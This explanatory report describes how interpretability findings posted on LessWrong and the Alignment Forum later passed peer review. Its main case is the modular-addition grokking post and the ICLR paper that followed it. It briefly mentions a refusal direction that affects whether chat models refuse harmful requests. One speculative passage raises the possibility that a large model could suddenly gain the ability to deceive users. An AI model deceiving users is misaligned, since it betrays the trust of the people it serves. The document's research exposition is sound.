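# Alignment findings that began as forum posts and passed peer review

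## How alignment findings are posted, reviewed and judged to have held up

AI alignment is research on getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. Researchers discuss much of this work on two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where they publish posts without prior peer review. Several well-known findings about the inner workings of neural networks appeared there first and later passed peer review at machine learning conferences. These are forum-first results, meaning that the post came before any conference paper or preprint (a paper its authors put online before or without peer review).

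Most of these findings belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computation a trained network performs. Researchers study the network's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and its activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). A post in August 2022 described the trigonometric algorithm that a small network had learned for modular addition, which wraps around like hours on a clock. A post in February 2023 dealt with glitch tokens, vocabulary items that make a language model behave erratically. Other posts in 2022 and 2023 covered steering vectors, which shift a model's behaviour when added to its activations, and sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few learned parts. A post in April 2024 described the refusal direction, a single direction inside chat models that affects whether they refuse a harmful request.

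This report covers only forum posts that later became accepted papers. It leaves out posts that turned out wrong and posts that nobody checked, so readers cannot use these cases to estimate how often forum posts are right.

### The forum route

LessWrong began in 2009 as a community blog about human reasoning. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, and his writing attracted people interested in both subjects, according to the *LessWrong FAQ*. The Alignment Forum came later, as a place for specialists. The LessWrong team announced a beta version on 10 July 2018 and launched the site on 29 October, according to a short history on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement.

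In the statement of purpose that the EA Forum reproduces, the founders said that alignment research needed to coordinate many people in many organisations, with quite different approaches. Two decades earlier, they said, they might have invested in a conference or a journal. With the internet available, they found more promise in a forum, which could support "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". On that reasoning, review of a post starts when it goes up, and anyone who chooses to read it is a reviewer.

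The Alignment Forum was also meant to give newcomers a way in. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) explained that every Alignment Forum post also appears on LessWrong, where outsiders can comment, and that forum members can promote good LessWrong posts and comments to the Alignment Forum. Users whose work is frequently promoted become candidates for membership. Someone with no academic position and no publications can therefore show a finding to the field's specialists on the day it is ready.

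Comments are the first check. They can arrive within hours, they carry an account name, and they stay under the post for later readers. Readers also vote, which gives the post a score called karma. The *LessWrong FAQ* asks people to upvote what they want to see more of, and it gives users with more karma more voting power. A high score therefore measures interest among established users more than it measures accuracy. Each week, moderators also pick about three posts they consider especially well written, insightful, instructive or otherwise important, and the site emails these to a list that had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. This curation brings a post more readers, one of whom may spot a mistake, but the stated criteria don't include whether anybody has rerun the experiment.

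Authors can edit a post after publishing it, which makes it harder to establish what they first claimed. A comment that looks mistaken now may have been right about an earlier version. LessWrong has a version history to deal with this. *New versions of posts in "Map and Territory"*, by one of the site's developers, describes three grades of change: a patch, such as a corrected typo; a minor update, which adds information; and a major update, after which the site marks older comments as outdated. The system at first covered only the posts in two books, and the developer planned to extend it to everyone.

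The slowest check is the Annual Review, which LessWrong describes as "kind of like our site's peer review process". Each winter, users review one calendar year's posts when they are one to two years old, on the theory that early enthusiasm has faded and flaws have had time to surface. The latest rules, for 2024's posts, are in *Are we full of bullshit?*, from the December 2025 announcement. A post needs two positive votes to reach a month of discussion, and at least one written review to reach the final vote. Each voter has 500 points. A vote of strength 1 uses one point, strength 4 uses ten and strength 9 uses 45, so a voter cannot give strong votes to a long list of favourites.

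Users wrote 4,826 posts in 2024, and *Voting results for the 2024 Review* reports that 671 were nominated. Of these, 196 received at least one review and a positive vote total, and the top 50 went on the site's "best of" page. In all, 94 people wrote reviews and 363 voted.

The Annual Review rewards posts that readers still value, which is an obvious weakness in a test of truth. A commenter on the December announcement complained that the process "isn't an attempt to falsify". Another replied that readers can easily find the fads by looking for posts with high karma and poor review results. If a critical review gains ten karma, it appears wherever the site displays the winning post, so readers at least see the objection alongside the claim.

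### The academic route

A machine learning paper usually becomes public on arXiv, a preprint server. According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv has long been the main channel for circulating papers before peer review in physics, mathematics and computer science. Volunteer subject specialists check that each submission is on topic, self-contained and scholarly in form, but they do not referee it or send the authors feedback.

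arXiv has tightened its submission rules since the refusal direction finding appeared in 2024. First-time submitters now need an endorsement from an established author, The Next Web reported. According to The Decoder, arXiv's computer science section accepts review articles and position papers only after they have passed peer review elsewhere. In July 2026, CERN Courier reported that authors who submit unchecked language model output, such as citations to papers that do not exist, risk a year's suspension. These rules keep out careless and mass-produced work, but they do not require moderators to test results.

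Machine learning relies more on conferences than on journals for formal peer review. The best known are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations), each with one main deadline a year. Each also hosts workshops, which are short meetings on a narrow subject that accept shorter or unfinished papers and review them lightly. A workshop paper usually does not count as a formal publication, so its authors can submit the work to a main conference afterwards. A finding that "was at NeurIPS" may therefore have appeared at either the main conference or a workshop. In *An Alignment Journal* (2026), the organisers of a planned journal for the field fault workshops for poor quality filters, though they have a rival venue to promote.

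At a main conference the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The authors submit the paper by the deadline, with their names removed.
2. The organisers assign several reviewers, partly from the pool of people who have submitted papers of their own. Each writes a report with a score, a list of faults and some questions, and stays anonymous.
3. In the rebuttal the authors answer in writing, often with new experiments, and the reviewers may change their scores.
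4. A senior reviewer, the area chair, weighs the reports and recommends acceptance or rejection.
5. The authors of an accepted paper prepare the camera-ready version, the final text, with whatever changes the reviews have led them to make.

Reviewer anonymity lets junior reviewers criticise a famous group without fear of reprisal, but the journal's organisers point out that it also lets lazy reviewers avoid being held accountable. Hiding the authors' names does little when a result first appeared on a forum, because a reviewer who has read the post knows who wrote the paper.

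Reviewers judge from the text whether a paper's evidence supports its claims, and conferences do not expect them to rerun the experiments. How well this serves alignment research is disputed. For example, *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* argues that reviews from a big conference will probably be useful but are unlikely to focus on alignment, and that deep feedback is hard to get for work that stays on arXiv or the Alignment Forum.

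ICLR and NeurIPS review papers on OpenReview, a website where the public can read the reviews of accepted papers. By comparing the reviews with the dated versions on arXiv, a reader can often tell whether a change to a paper came before or after its reviews. The timing alone doesn't show who prompted the change, because authors who add an experiment after the reviews may have already planned it or taken the idea from a comment under the original post.

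### Tokens, directions and ablation

Before a language model processes text, software splits the text into tokens. Each token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary, which typically has tens of thousands of items or more. For each item, the model stores a list of numbers, or vector, learned in training and called the token's embedding. All later processing is arithmetic on such vectors.

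Almost all current language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. The model keeps a running vector for each token in the input, which researchers call the residual stream. The vector starts as the token's embedding. Each layer uses that vector and those of earlier tokens to compute an update, which it adds to the vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

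Real residual streams have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that a toy model has two layers and that the token "sincerely" has the embedding (1, 2). The first layer adds (2, −1) and the second adds (1, 1), so the stream ends at (4, 2).

A direction is a vector of length 1. For example, d = (0.6, 0.8) is a direction because its length is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. The component of the stream along d is the sum of the products of their matching entries, 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4. Because the stream is a sum, applying the same calculation to each of its sources gives that source's share of the 4.

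| Source | Vector it adds | Stream so far | Contribution along d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 2.2 |
| First layer | (2, −1) | (3, 1) | 0.4 |
| Second layer | (1, 1) | (4, 2) | 1.4 |

Now suppose that, over many texts, the component along d is near 4 when the writing is formal and near 0 when it is casual. For instance, a token in a casual message might end at (2, −1.5), where the component is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. The toy model then represents formality along d. Formality depends on both coordinates, so someone who looked at one coordinate at a time could miss it.

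So far this is only a correlation. To test whether the model uses the direction, researchers ablate it, meaning they remove the component and see which behaviour changes. They replace the vector x with x − (x·d)d, where x·d is the component just calculated. Here that gives (4, 2) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2), whose component along d is 0.96 − 0.96 = 0. The part of the vector at right angles to d is unchanged. If the model now writes casually and is otherwise as capable as before, d plays some part in producing formal text. Researchers can also ablate a piece of the network. Without the second layer's (1, 1), the stream ends at (3, 1), and the component falls from 4 to 2.6.

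Two groups can ablate what they both call the same direction and report different numbers without either making a mistake, because the details of an ablation can change its outcome. A component of exactly zero may be a value that the later layers never received in training, so some researchers substitute the component's average over many texts. If that average is 1.5, the vector becomes (1.6, −1.2) + 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.5, 0). A later layer may also add the component back, in which case ablating after every layer removes more of it than ablating at one point.

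### Three tests of whether a finding held up

A claim about a network has three parts that can fail separately. The effect, which is what the authors measured, holds up if other people who repeat the measurement get about the same result. The explanation, which is the authors' account of why the effect happens, holds up if it survives harder experiments that would come out differently if a rival account were true. The scope, which is how widely the authors say the finding applies, is tested on new models.

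An invented example shows how the verdicts can differ. In a forum post, researchers report that ablating a direction in a chat model cuts the share of replies that readers judge formal from 90% to 20%. Their explanation is that the model represents formality along this direction, and they claim that chat models in general do the same.

A second group repeats the procedure on the same model and gets a drop from 88% to 23%, so the effect has held up. But the formal texts in the original set also used longer words. To separate the two, the second group writes some formal notes in short words and some casual ones in long words, and finds that the component tracks word length rather than formality. The ablation had made the model avoid long words, and readers had mistaken the short words for informality. The explanation has failed, although the figures in the original post need no correction.

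The group can also test how widely the finding applies by ablating the corresponding direction in five newer models. If formality drops in four of them, the effect generalizes well, even if the explanation for it is wrong. If it drops in only one, the finding is true of the original model but generalizes poorly.

The tests also take different amounts of time. With public code and weights, an outsider may be able to check an effect in an afternoon. Testing an explanation requires a good rival explanation, which can take years to think of, and a paper can pass peer review long before then. How widely a finding applies remains an open question for as long as developers release new models, so any verdict on its scope should include the date it was made.

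## August 2022: the modular-addition circuit on the Alignment Forum

On 15 August 2022, Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum published *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* on the Alignment Forum, with a Colab notebook where anyone can read and run the experiments' code online. The post used the weights of a small transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 113 to explain how the network did the addition. Nanda then used that explanation to study a puzzle about training that OpenAI researchers had reported seven months earlier.

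Nanda had left the AI company Anthropic a few months earlier to do independent research, according to *Interlude*, a short announcement on his website. Lieberum did the early work, reproducing the puzzle in a one-layer network and noticing that its weights and activations were periodic, meaning that they rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. Nanda did the rest of the analysis and wrote the post. He admitted that he started the project on holiday because the problem gripped him, and that his reasons for thinking it relevant to alignment came later.

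### Grokking

In the puzzle called grokking, a network first memorises its training data and only much later, often abruptly, starts to answer correctly on data it has never seen. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported this in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers to fill in the gaps in tables of results, such as the table for division modulo 97. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

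In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the division table and got nearly all of those equations right in fewer than 1,000 updates to its weights. On the other half, it made almost no progress until about 100,000 updates and needed close to a million to get nearly everything right. Anyone who had stopped at 10,000 updates would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

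The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. On one task, when the training set was around 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median delay by 40–50%. Power and colleagues also found that weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, more than halved the data a network needed compared with most other changes to the training. When they plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition, the weights formed a circle, but they did not work out what calculation the network was doing with it.

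### The task and the network

Nanda and Lieberum chose addition modulo 113, a prime number. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. There are 113² = 12,769 possible input pairs. The network trained on 30% of them, about 3,830, and was tested on the other 8,900 or so.

The input consists of three tokens: the numbers a and b and an equals sign. In the network's single layer, attention copies information from the two numbers into the residual stream at the equals sign. Each of 512 neurons then calculates a weighted sum of the entries in that stream and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule known as ReLU. The network converts the result into a score for each of the 113 possible answers, and the scores into probabilities.

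Training lasted 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs, with one update per epoch. The optimiser AdamW, with strong weight decay, adjusted the weights to lower the loss, a measure of error that falls as the network gives more probability to the right answers. On the training pairs the loss fell sharply within the first 1,000 epochs. On the test pairs it rose at first and fell only between roughly epochs 9,000 and 13,000. With weight decay a hundredth as strong, the network still grokked but took 60 times as long.

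The experiment is small. One public replication, *Grokking on modular addition*, uses the same modulus, data fraction and number of epochs, and takes about 21 minutes on a single data-centre graphics card.

### The algorithm

On a clock with seven hours, moving the hand forward four hours from 5 brings it to 2. The network also adds by rotation. It stores each position as the cosine and sine of an angle, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle.

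The angle for the number a is wa, where w = 2πk/p and 2π is a full turn. The whole number k is the frequency. With k = 1, the numbers run once around the circle in their usual order. With k = 2, each step is twice as long and the numbers go around twice. In the notation of the later conference paper, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, the calculation runs as follows:

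1. The embedding of a supplies cos(wa) and sin(wa), and the embedding of b supplies cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Attention and the neurons multiply these values in pairs, giving cos(wa)cos(wb), sin(wa)sin(wb), sin(wa)cos(wb) and cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The network adds and subtracts the products. By the angle-addition identities of school trigonometry,
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
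4. For each possible answer c, it calculates
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
5. It does all this for several frequencies at once and adds up the results, with some weight on each. The total is the score for c.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Because p is prime, that happens for only one possible answer, a + b modulo p. The wrap-around needs no separate step because when a + b exceeds p, the angle has gone k extra times around the circle, which leaves its cosine and sine unchanged.

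Most of this is easy for a neural network. Each of the 113 numbers has its own embedding, which can hold that number's cosine and sine. In the last identity, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each answer, so the network can keep them in its weights, and the calculation is again a weighted sum.

The hard part is multiplying a value that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do some of this, because it multiplies information from each token by a weight that itself depends on the input. Nanda was surprised to find that the neurons also did it. He gave this approximation:

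ReLU(0.5 + cos(wa) + cos(wb)) ≈ 0.71 + 0.695cos(wa) + 0.695cos(wb) + 0.43cos(wa)cos(wb)

The neuron receives only a sum, but the kink in ReLU at zero creates a product term in its output. The other terms cancel out when the network combines many neurons into the final scores.

### A worked example

Take p = 7, k = 1, a = 5 and b = 4. The sum is 9, so the right answer is 2. Here w = 2π/7, which is about 51.4 degrees, and the embeddings supply these values:

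- cos(5w) = −0.223 and sin(5w) = −0.975
- cos(4w) = −0.901 and sin(4w) = −0.434

The identities give the cosine and sine for the sum:

- cos(9w) = (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) = 0.201 − 0.423 = −0.222
- sin(9w) = (−0.975)(−0.901) + (−0.223)(−0.434) = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975

To score the answer 2, the network combines these with cos(2w) = −0.223 and sin(2w) = 0.975. The result is (−0.222)(−0.223) + (0.975)(0.975), or 1 after rounding. The same calculation for every possible answer gives:

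| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The right answer wins comfortably, with its nearest rivals, 1 and 3, at 0.62.

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are much closer together. If k = 1, an answer that is wrong by one scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The right answer still scores highest, but the probabilities depend on the gaps between scores. To get a gap of 10, the network would have to multiply the scores by about 6,500, and weight decay penalises the large weights this would take.

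A different single frequency does not help, because it only changes which wrong answer scores almost as high as the right one. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by one scores 0.71, but an answer that is wrong by eight scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112, which is one short of a full cycle of 113.

Adding several frequencies solves the problem, because each has its near misses in different places. The network in the post used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, the right answer scores 5, because every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 there. The best wrong answer, off by 16, scores about 2.6, so multiplying the scores by only about four gives a gap of 10. The real network weighted the frequencies unequally, but the waves still reinforce one another at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere.

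### Evidence from the trained network

Nanda had not guessed the algorithm in advance or done anything in training to encourage it. He found it with the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of 113 numbers as the sum of a constant, 56 cosine waves and 56 sine waves. Any list can be rewritten this way, so the presence of waves in a network proves nothing, but the number of waves needed is informative. Nanda and Lieberum reasoned that if the network had no special use for the waves, all 56 frequencies should appear at roughly equal strength.

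Only six frequencies had any appreciable size in the embeddings, the five above and k = 31. Strong weight decay shrinks unused weights to almost nothing, so the network was probably using the waves that survived. The waves may also explain the circle in the plot by Power and colleagues, since plotting cos(wa) against sin(wa) gives a circle. They had traced their circle by joining numbers that differ by 8. For a modulus of 97, a wave with k = 12 would place those numbers side by side, because 8 × 12 = 96.

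The neurons fell mostly into five clusters, one for each frequency. For a neuron in the k = 42 cluster, Nanda wrote the activation as a constant plus waves in a, waves in b and products of the two, all at that frequency. The formula accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the neuron's activation across all pairs. To check that such formulas left out nothing the network needed, he replaced the neurons' activations with them, and the loss stayed the same. For the conference paper, Nanda and colleagues did a similar replacement on 433 of the 512 neurons, and the loss rose by only 3%.

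The most direct test used the network's final scores. If the algorithm is right, the score for every a, b and c should be close to a weighted sum of five cosines of the form cos(w(a+b−c)). Nanda and Lieberum fitted the five weights and found that the sum explained 95% of the variation in the scores. A formula with five adjustable numbers is very unlikely to fit 113³ (about 1.44 million) scores that well by chance. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's reduced the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the remaining 5% of the variation had been making the answers slightly worse. Some of that variation was probably left over from memorisation, because the finished network still did slightly better on the training pairs than on the test pairs.

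Nanda also used ablation to follow the algorithm through training. He removed the parts of the scores that depend on cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) and measured the loss on the training pairs. Removing two components out of 12,769 should barely affect the loss of a network that had only memorised the pairs, but should greatly increase the loss of one that used the algorithm. The removal made almost no difference early in training. Its effect grew smoothly from about epoch 1,000, thousands of epochs before the test loss fell. This ruled out one existing idea about grokking, that the network moves at random among solutions that fit the training data until it finds one that generalises. Such measurements, which the conference paper called progress measures, became the paper's main subject.

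The evidence for the algorithm was strong for this one network. Nanda had also examined several others, though not exhaustively, and found that the frequencies they used varied with the random starting weights. A simpler network with no attention learned the same algorithm, using its neurons for all of the multiplication. He also listed things he could not explain about the main network. Its embeddings contained a sixth frequency that the neurons did not use, and one group of neurons was always active. The network also changed slightly again at epoch 43,000, and he analysed it at epoch 40,000 to avoid that complication.

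### Phase changes and the wider claims

Nanda considered the link between grokking and phase changes his most important claim, ahead of the algorithm. By phase changes he meant sudden improvements in a network's performance during training. He did not formally define the term and said that, for now, he preferred to rely on knowing one when he saw it.

He opened the main parts of the post with notes headed "epistemic status", which told readers how sure he was. His stated confidence varied a good deal from claim to claim.

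| Claim in the post | Confidence Nanda stated |
|---|---|
| The network adds by the trigonometric algorithm | "pretty confident" |
| How and why the algorithm develops during training | "shakier" |
| Small networks go through phase changes, and grok when data is limited | "confident" |
| The same holds for larger, realistic models | "more speculative" |
| Why phase changes and grokking happen | "could easily be totally wrong" |

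The experiments behind the third claim covered four tasks: modular addition, ordinary addition of five-digit numbers, continuing a repeated sequence, and picking out the largest item in a list. With plenty of data, the loss on each task dropped suddenly for training and test examples alike. When Nanda and Lieberum cut the data and applied weight decay, the test loss dropped later than the training loss, and the network grokked. For five-digit addition, 700 examples out of some ten billion possible pairs were enough. Earlier demonstrations had trained on a large share of a small table, so the network might have been filling in between known entries. That explanation is much less plausible with so few examples.

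In Nanda's explanation, a general solution has several parts that are useful only in combination. In the modular-addition network, for example, waves in the embeddings are useless unless the neurons multiply them and the output weights read off the result. Early in training, each part is crude, so improving any one of them barely lowers the loss. The network memorises first because memorising needs no such coordination. But storing thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than the general solution does, so weight decay keeps favouring the general solution. As each part improves, the others become more useful, and the process speeds up. Once the general solution works well enough, weight decay removes the memorised answers and the test loss falls sharply.

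This account does not easily explain the best-known run in the original grokking paper, in which the network grokked even though Power and colleagues used no weight decay. For the account to hold, something else in the training must have favoured the simpler solution.

*The Slingshot Mechanism* (2022), by Vimal Thilak and colleagues, had already put forward one candidate. It described training runs that switched repeatedly between stable and unstable periods, and reported that without explicit regularisation (weight decay or some other pressure towards simple solutions), grokking happened almost only as one of these "slingshots" began. Nanda traced the accompanying spikes in loss largely to rounding. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounded any loss much below 10⁻⁷ to zero, so examples that the network had memorised very well dropped out of training and disturbed the next updates. When he used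 more precise numbers, the spikes in his main run disappeared and the network still grokked. This shows that slingshots are unnecessary for grokking when there is weight decay, but it does not refute Thilak and colleagues' claim, which was about training without it.

Other researchers soon found grokking in settings where Nanda's explanation fits less well. Two months after the post, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attributed grokking to the overall size of a network's weights. They argued that training loss is low for any weights above a certain size, while test loss is low only within a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data at once but generalise only after its weights have shrunk. They used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic tasks. They still thought grokking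 was so dramatic on arithmetic because of how networks learn to represent the numbers, which is compatible with part of Nanda's explanation.

In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves. A linear regression has no layers whose parts must learn to work together. Nanda's explanation, which relies on feedback between such parts, may therefore hold for the modular-addition network but cannot account for every case of grokking.

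In the post, Nanda and Lieberum conjectured that phase changes are everywhere. A large model's loss usually falls smoothly, but they suggested that the smooth curve might be the sum of many small, sudden improvements at different times. Their best evidence was five-digit addition, where the loss on each of the six digits in the answer had its own sudden drop. If large models behave the same way, a dangerous ability such as deceiving users could appear with little warning. Nanda called this highly speculative and pointed out that such an ability might depend on many circuits and so develop gradually. He thought grokking itself was probably not relevant to large language models, which at the time rarely saw the same text twice in training.

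He later became more cautious about what others should take from the work, writing in a review of the post for LessWrong's Annual Review that people overrated both the algorithm and the insight into grokking. He said that grokking was fragile and appeared only when the settings were just right, and that his techniques were too specific to modular addition to be much use on real models. In his view, the main contribution was to prove that someone could recover a non-trivial, unexpected algorithm from a trained network.

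### The comments

The post drew 18 comments. No commenter reported rerunning the notebook, and most of the technical questions were about the explanation. One reader noticed that Nanda had called the test loss "low" during the long wait when he meant "high", and the post has since been corrected.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a frequent writer on AI forecasting, asked why training would strengthen the general solution while it was still too weak to be useful. Training penalises larger weights, and weakening the memorised answers to offset that penalty should raise the loss. Nanda replied that his ablations showed the general solution gaining strength throughout this period, which had surprised him too. He guessed that the network was weakening its memorised answers at the same time, but said he had not looked closely enough to be confident.

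The most detailed objection came from a user called dsj, who argued that phase changes were an artefact of AdamW. Gradient descent, the simplest optimiser, moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how strongly the loss depends on that weight. AdamW divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so all the weights move at about the same speed.

To show why this might matter, dsj imagined a model with 100 training examples and 101 weights, with all the weights starting at zero. Each of the first 100 weights affects a different example, and the last one affects them all. The model fits an example when that example's own weight and the shared weight add to 1. It can memorise by setting the first 100 weights to 1, or generalise by setting only the shared weight to 1.

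Under gradient descent, all 100 examples contribute to the shared weight's gradient, so it moves 100 times as fast as the other weights. It ends at 100/101 and each of the others at 1/101, which is almost pure generalisation from the start. Under AdamW, every weight moves at the same speed and stops at ½, so the model half memorises. The sum of the squared weights is about 25 for this solution and about 1 for the gradient descent solution. dsj expected weight decay to move the model slowly from the half-memorised solution to the generalising one, and this late shift would look like grokking.

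On 19 January 2023, dsj added a note to the comment withdrawing the argument. dsj had assumed that the shared weight would resist weight decay more strongly than the others, because more examples depend on it. But AdamW's rescaling also removes that advantage, so all the weights remain equal when the model trains on all the examples at once, as Nanda's did. When dsj ran the model on random batches of ten examples, AdamW put less weight on memorisation, but it did so from the beginning, and the model never grokked.

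The withdrawal left open whether gradient descent would also produce phase changes. Nanda had listed that question in the post as a suggestion for further work, and warned that the experiment would need a much higher learning rate. The loss can be around 10⁻⁷ by the time a network has memorised its training data, and the steps in gradient descent shrink with the loss, so the weights would otherwise barely change.

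## August 2022 to May 2023: turning the grokking post into an ICLR paper

The post became a conference paper in under nine months, with three more authors and a different main claim. Nanda and colleagues posted a preprint on arXiv on 12 January 2023. Nanda says arXiv had already rejected the paper twice. Its moderators do not test results, so the rejections are not evidence against the findings. ICLR accepted the paper, and the conference website lists it as an oral presentation and a "top 25% paper". The conference took place in Kigali, Rwanda, from 1 to 5 May 2023. Nanda and colleagues revised the arXiv version in October 2023.

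Lawrence Chan and Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, joined the project, as did Jess Smith, an independent researcher. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Nanda worked out the algorithm and found the two main progress measures. Chan did much of the framing and technical writing, and analysed how far the results held in other small transformers. Smith trained networks with different random starting weights, architectures and settings. Steinhardt edited the text, helped clarify the results and suggested presenting the work in terms of progress measures.

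At Steinhardt's suggestion, the paper shifted its emphasis away from phase changes, the subject of the post's main claim. The paper's main claim is that researchers can reverse-engineer a trained network, use what they learn to design new measurements, and then track the gradual development of an ability that seems to appear suddenly. Modular addition is the worked example.

### More evidence for the algorithm

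The paper analyses the same network as the post, with the same five key frequencies. Most of the new tests concern the last step, where a 113 × 512 table of weights turns the activations of the network's 512 neurons into scores for the 113 possible answers. If the network uses the trigonometric algorithm, the table should be a combination of only ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. Nanda and colleagues rebuilt the table from those ten patterns, and the part left over was less than 0.55% of the size of the original.

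Each pattern has a matching direction in the neurons' activations, and the component along that direction should vary as cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)). In all ten cases, one such wave explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variation.

The authors also ran several ablations. For comparison, a network that gives all 113 answers the same probability has a loss of ln 113, or about 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
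|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the parts of the neurons' activations that depend on cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only 40 of the 12,769 wave components in the scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |

The improvements in the middle rows reach 77%, but they matter little in practice because the network was already almost perfect. More importantly, removing nearly everything outside the algorithm did no harm. When the ten directions were removed instead, the network did worse than guessing. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the scores also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not hurt.

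Nanda and colleagues wrote in the abstract that they had "fully" reverse engineered the algorithm. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activation, but it described the other 79 less well. Nanda later acknowledged that they had not fully understood some details of this network. The evidence for the algorithm is very strong, but "fully" is a slight overstatement for the network as a whole.

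For the paper, the authors trained the main design from five random sets of starting weights, and it grokked every time. They also varied the number of layers, the share of the data used for training and the prime modulus, and described the results as broadly consistent. These runs widened the claim to small transformers trained on modular addition. The authors also reproduced grokking on several other algorithmic tasks, but that is a separate finding, since a network can grok a task without using this algorithm.

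### Restricted loss and excluded loss

A progress measure is a measurement that changes smoothly before a sudden change in behaviour and is causally linked to that change. The term comes from a 2022 paper by Boaz Barak and colleagues, who used theory to show which mechanism training should strengthen. Nanda and colleagues instead found their measures by studying the trained network.

Both measures start from the network's scores. For any one answer, the network produces a score for each of the 12,769 input pairs. A two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites these scores as a sum of 12,769 components, nearly all of which are a wave in a multiplied by a wave in b. For each key frequency, four of these products combine to give cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), so the five key frequencies have 20 products in total.

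**Restricted loss** is the loss after deleting everything except those 20 components and a constant. The deletion removes whatever the algorithm does not use, including memorised answers, so restricted loss measures how well the network would do with the algorithm alone.

**Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. This deletion removes the algorithm, so the loss measures how well the network would do from memory. Memorised answers should remain mostly intact, because they do not depend on those few frequencies.

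Nanda had used versions of restricted loss and excluded loss in the post. He called restricted loss "trig loss" and found that it was almost identical on training and test pairs, as expected if it leaves out memorisation. His excluded loss removed one frequency at a time. The paper's version removes all five, which is a cleaner test because a network that has lost one frequency can still use the other four.

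A simplified example shows why these measures can change with little sign of it in the ordinary losses. Suppose the right answer on training pairs always scores 16, partly from the algorithm and partly from memory, and every wrong answer scores 0. On unseen pairs, the memorised part of the score goes to a wrong answer instead.

| Stage | Score from algorithm | Score from memory | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
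|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 | 16 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 4.7 | 16 |
| Middle | 4 | 12 | 0.00001 | 0.0007 | 1.1 | 8 |
| Late | 16 | 0 | 0.00001 | 4.7 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

In the middle stage, the training loss has not changed. The algorithm already works, so the restricted loss is much better than guessing. The test loss is still worse than guessing because the memorised answers outweigh the algorithm's output.

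### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Nanda and colleagues used the two measures to divide the main network's training into three phases, after which the network was stable. They also tracked the sum of the squared weights, which weight decay pushes down, and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. A high coefficient here means that a few frequencies account for most of the size of the weights.

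Memorisation lasted until about epoch 1,400. The training and excluded losses fell together, while the restricted and test losses stayed high. The network was fitting its training pairs without the frequencies it later used.

During circuit formation, from epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the training and test losses were flat. The excluded loss rose because the network's success on the training pairs depended increasingly on the algorithm. The restricted loss began to fall, and so did the sum of the squared weights, which suggests that weight decay was driving the change.

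Cleanup lasted from epoch 9,400 to 14,000. The excluded loss levelled off and the test loss suddenly fell. The squared weights fell and the Gini coefficient rose, both sharply, as one would expect if weight decay was removing the memorised answers. On this account, the abrupt improvement in grokking came from the removal of the memorised answers, after the network had learned the new solution.

The post had divided the same training run into five stages, some of which overlapped. The algorithm improved rapidly in the third, from epoch 8,000 to 12,000, and the network discarded its memorised answers in the fourth, from 9,000 to 13,000. The paper's three phases are easier to follow, but they make the sequence look tidier than it was. The restricted loss was still falling during cleanup, and its curve bends at about the point where grokking begins. The measurements support the claim that the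 algorithm developed gradually for thousands of epochs before the test loss fell, but give less support to the idea that it was complete by then.

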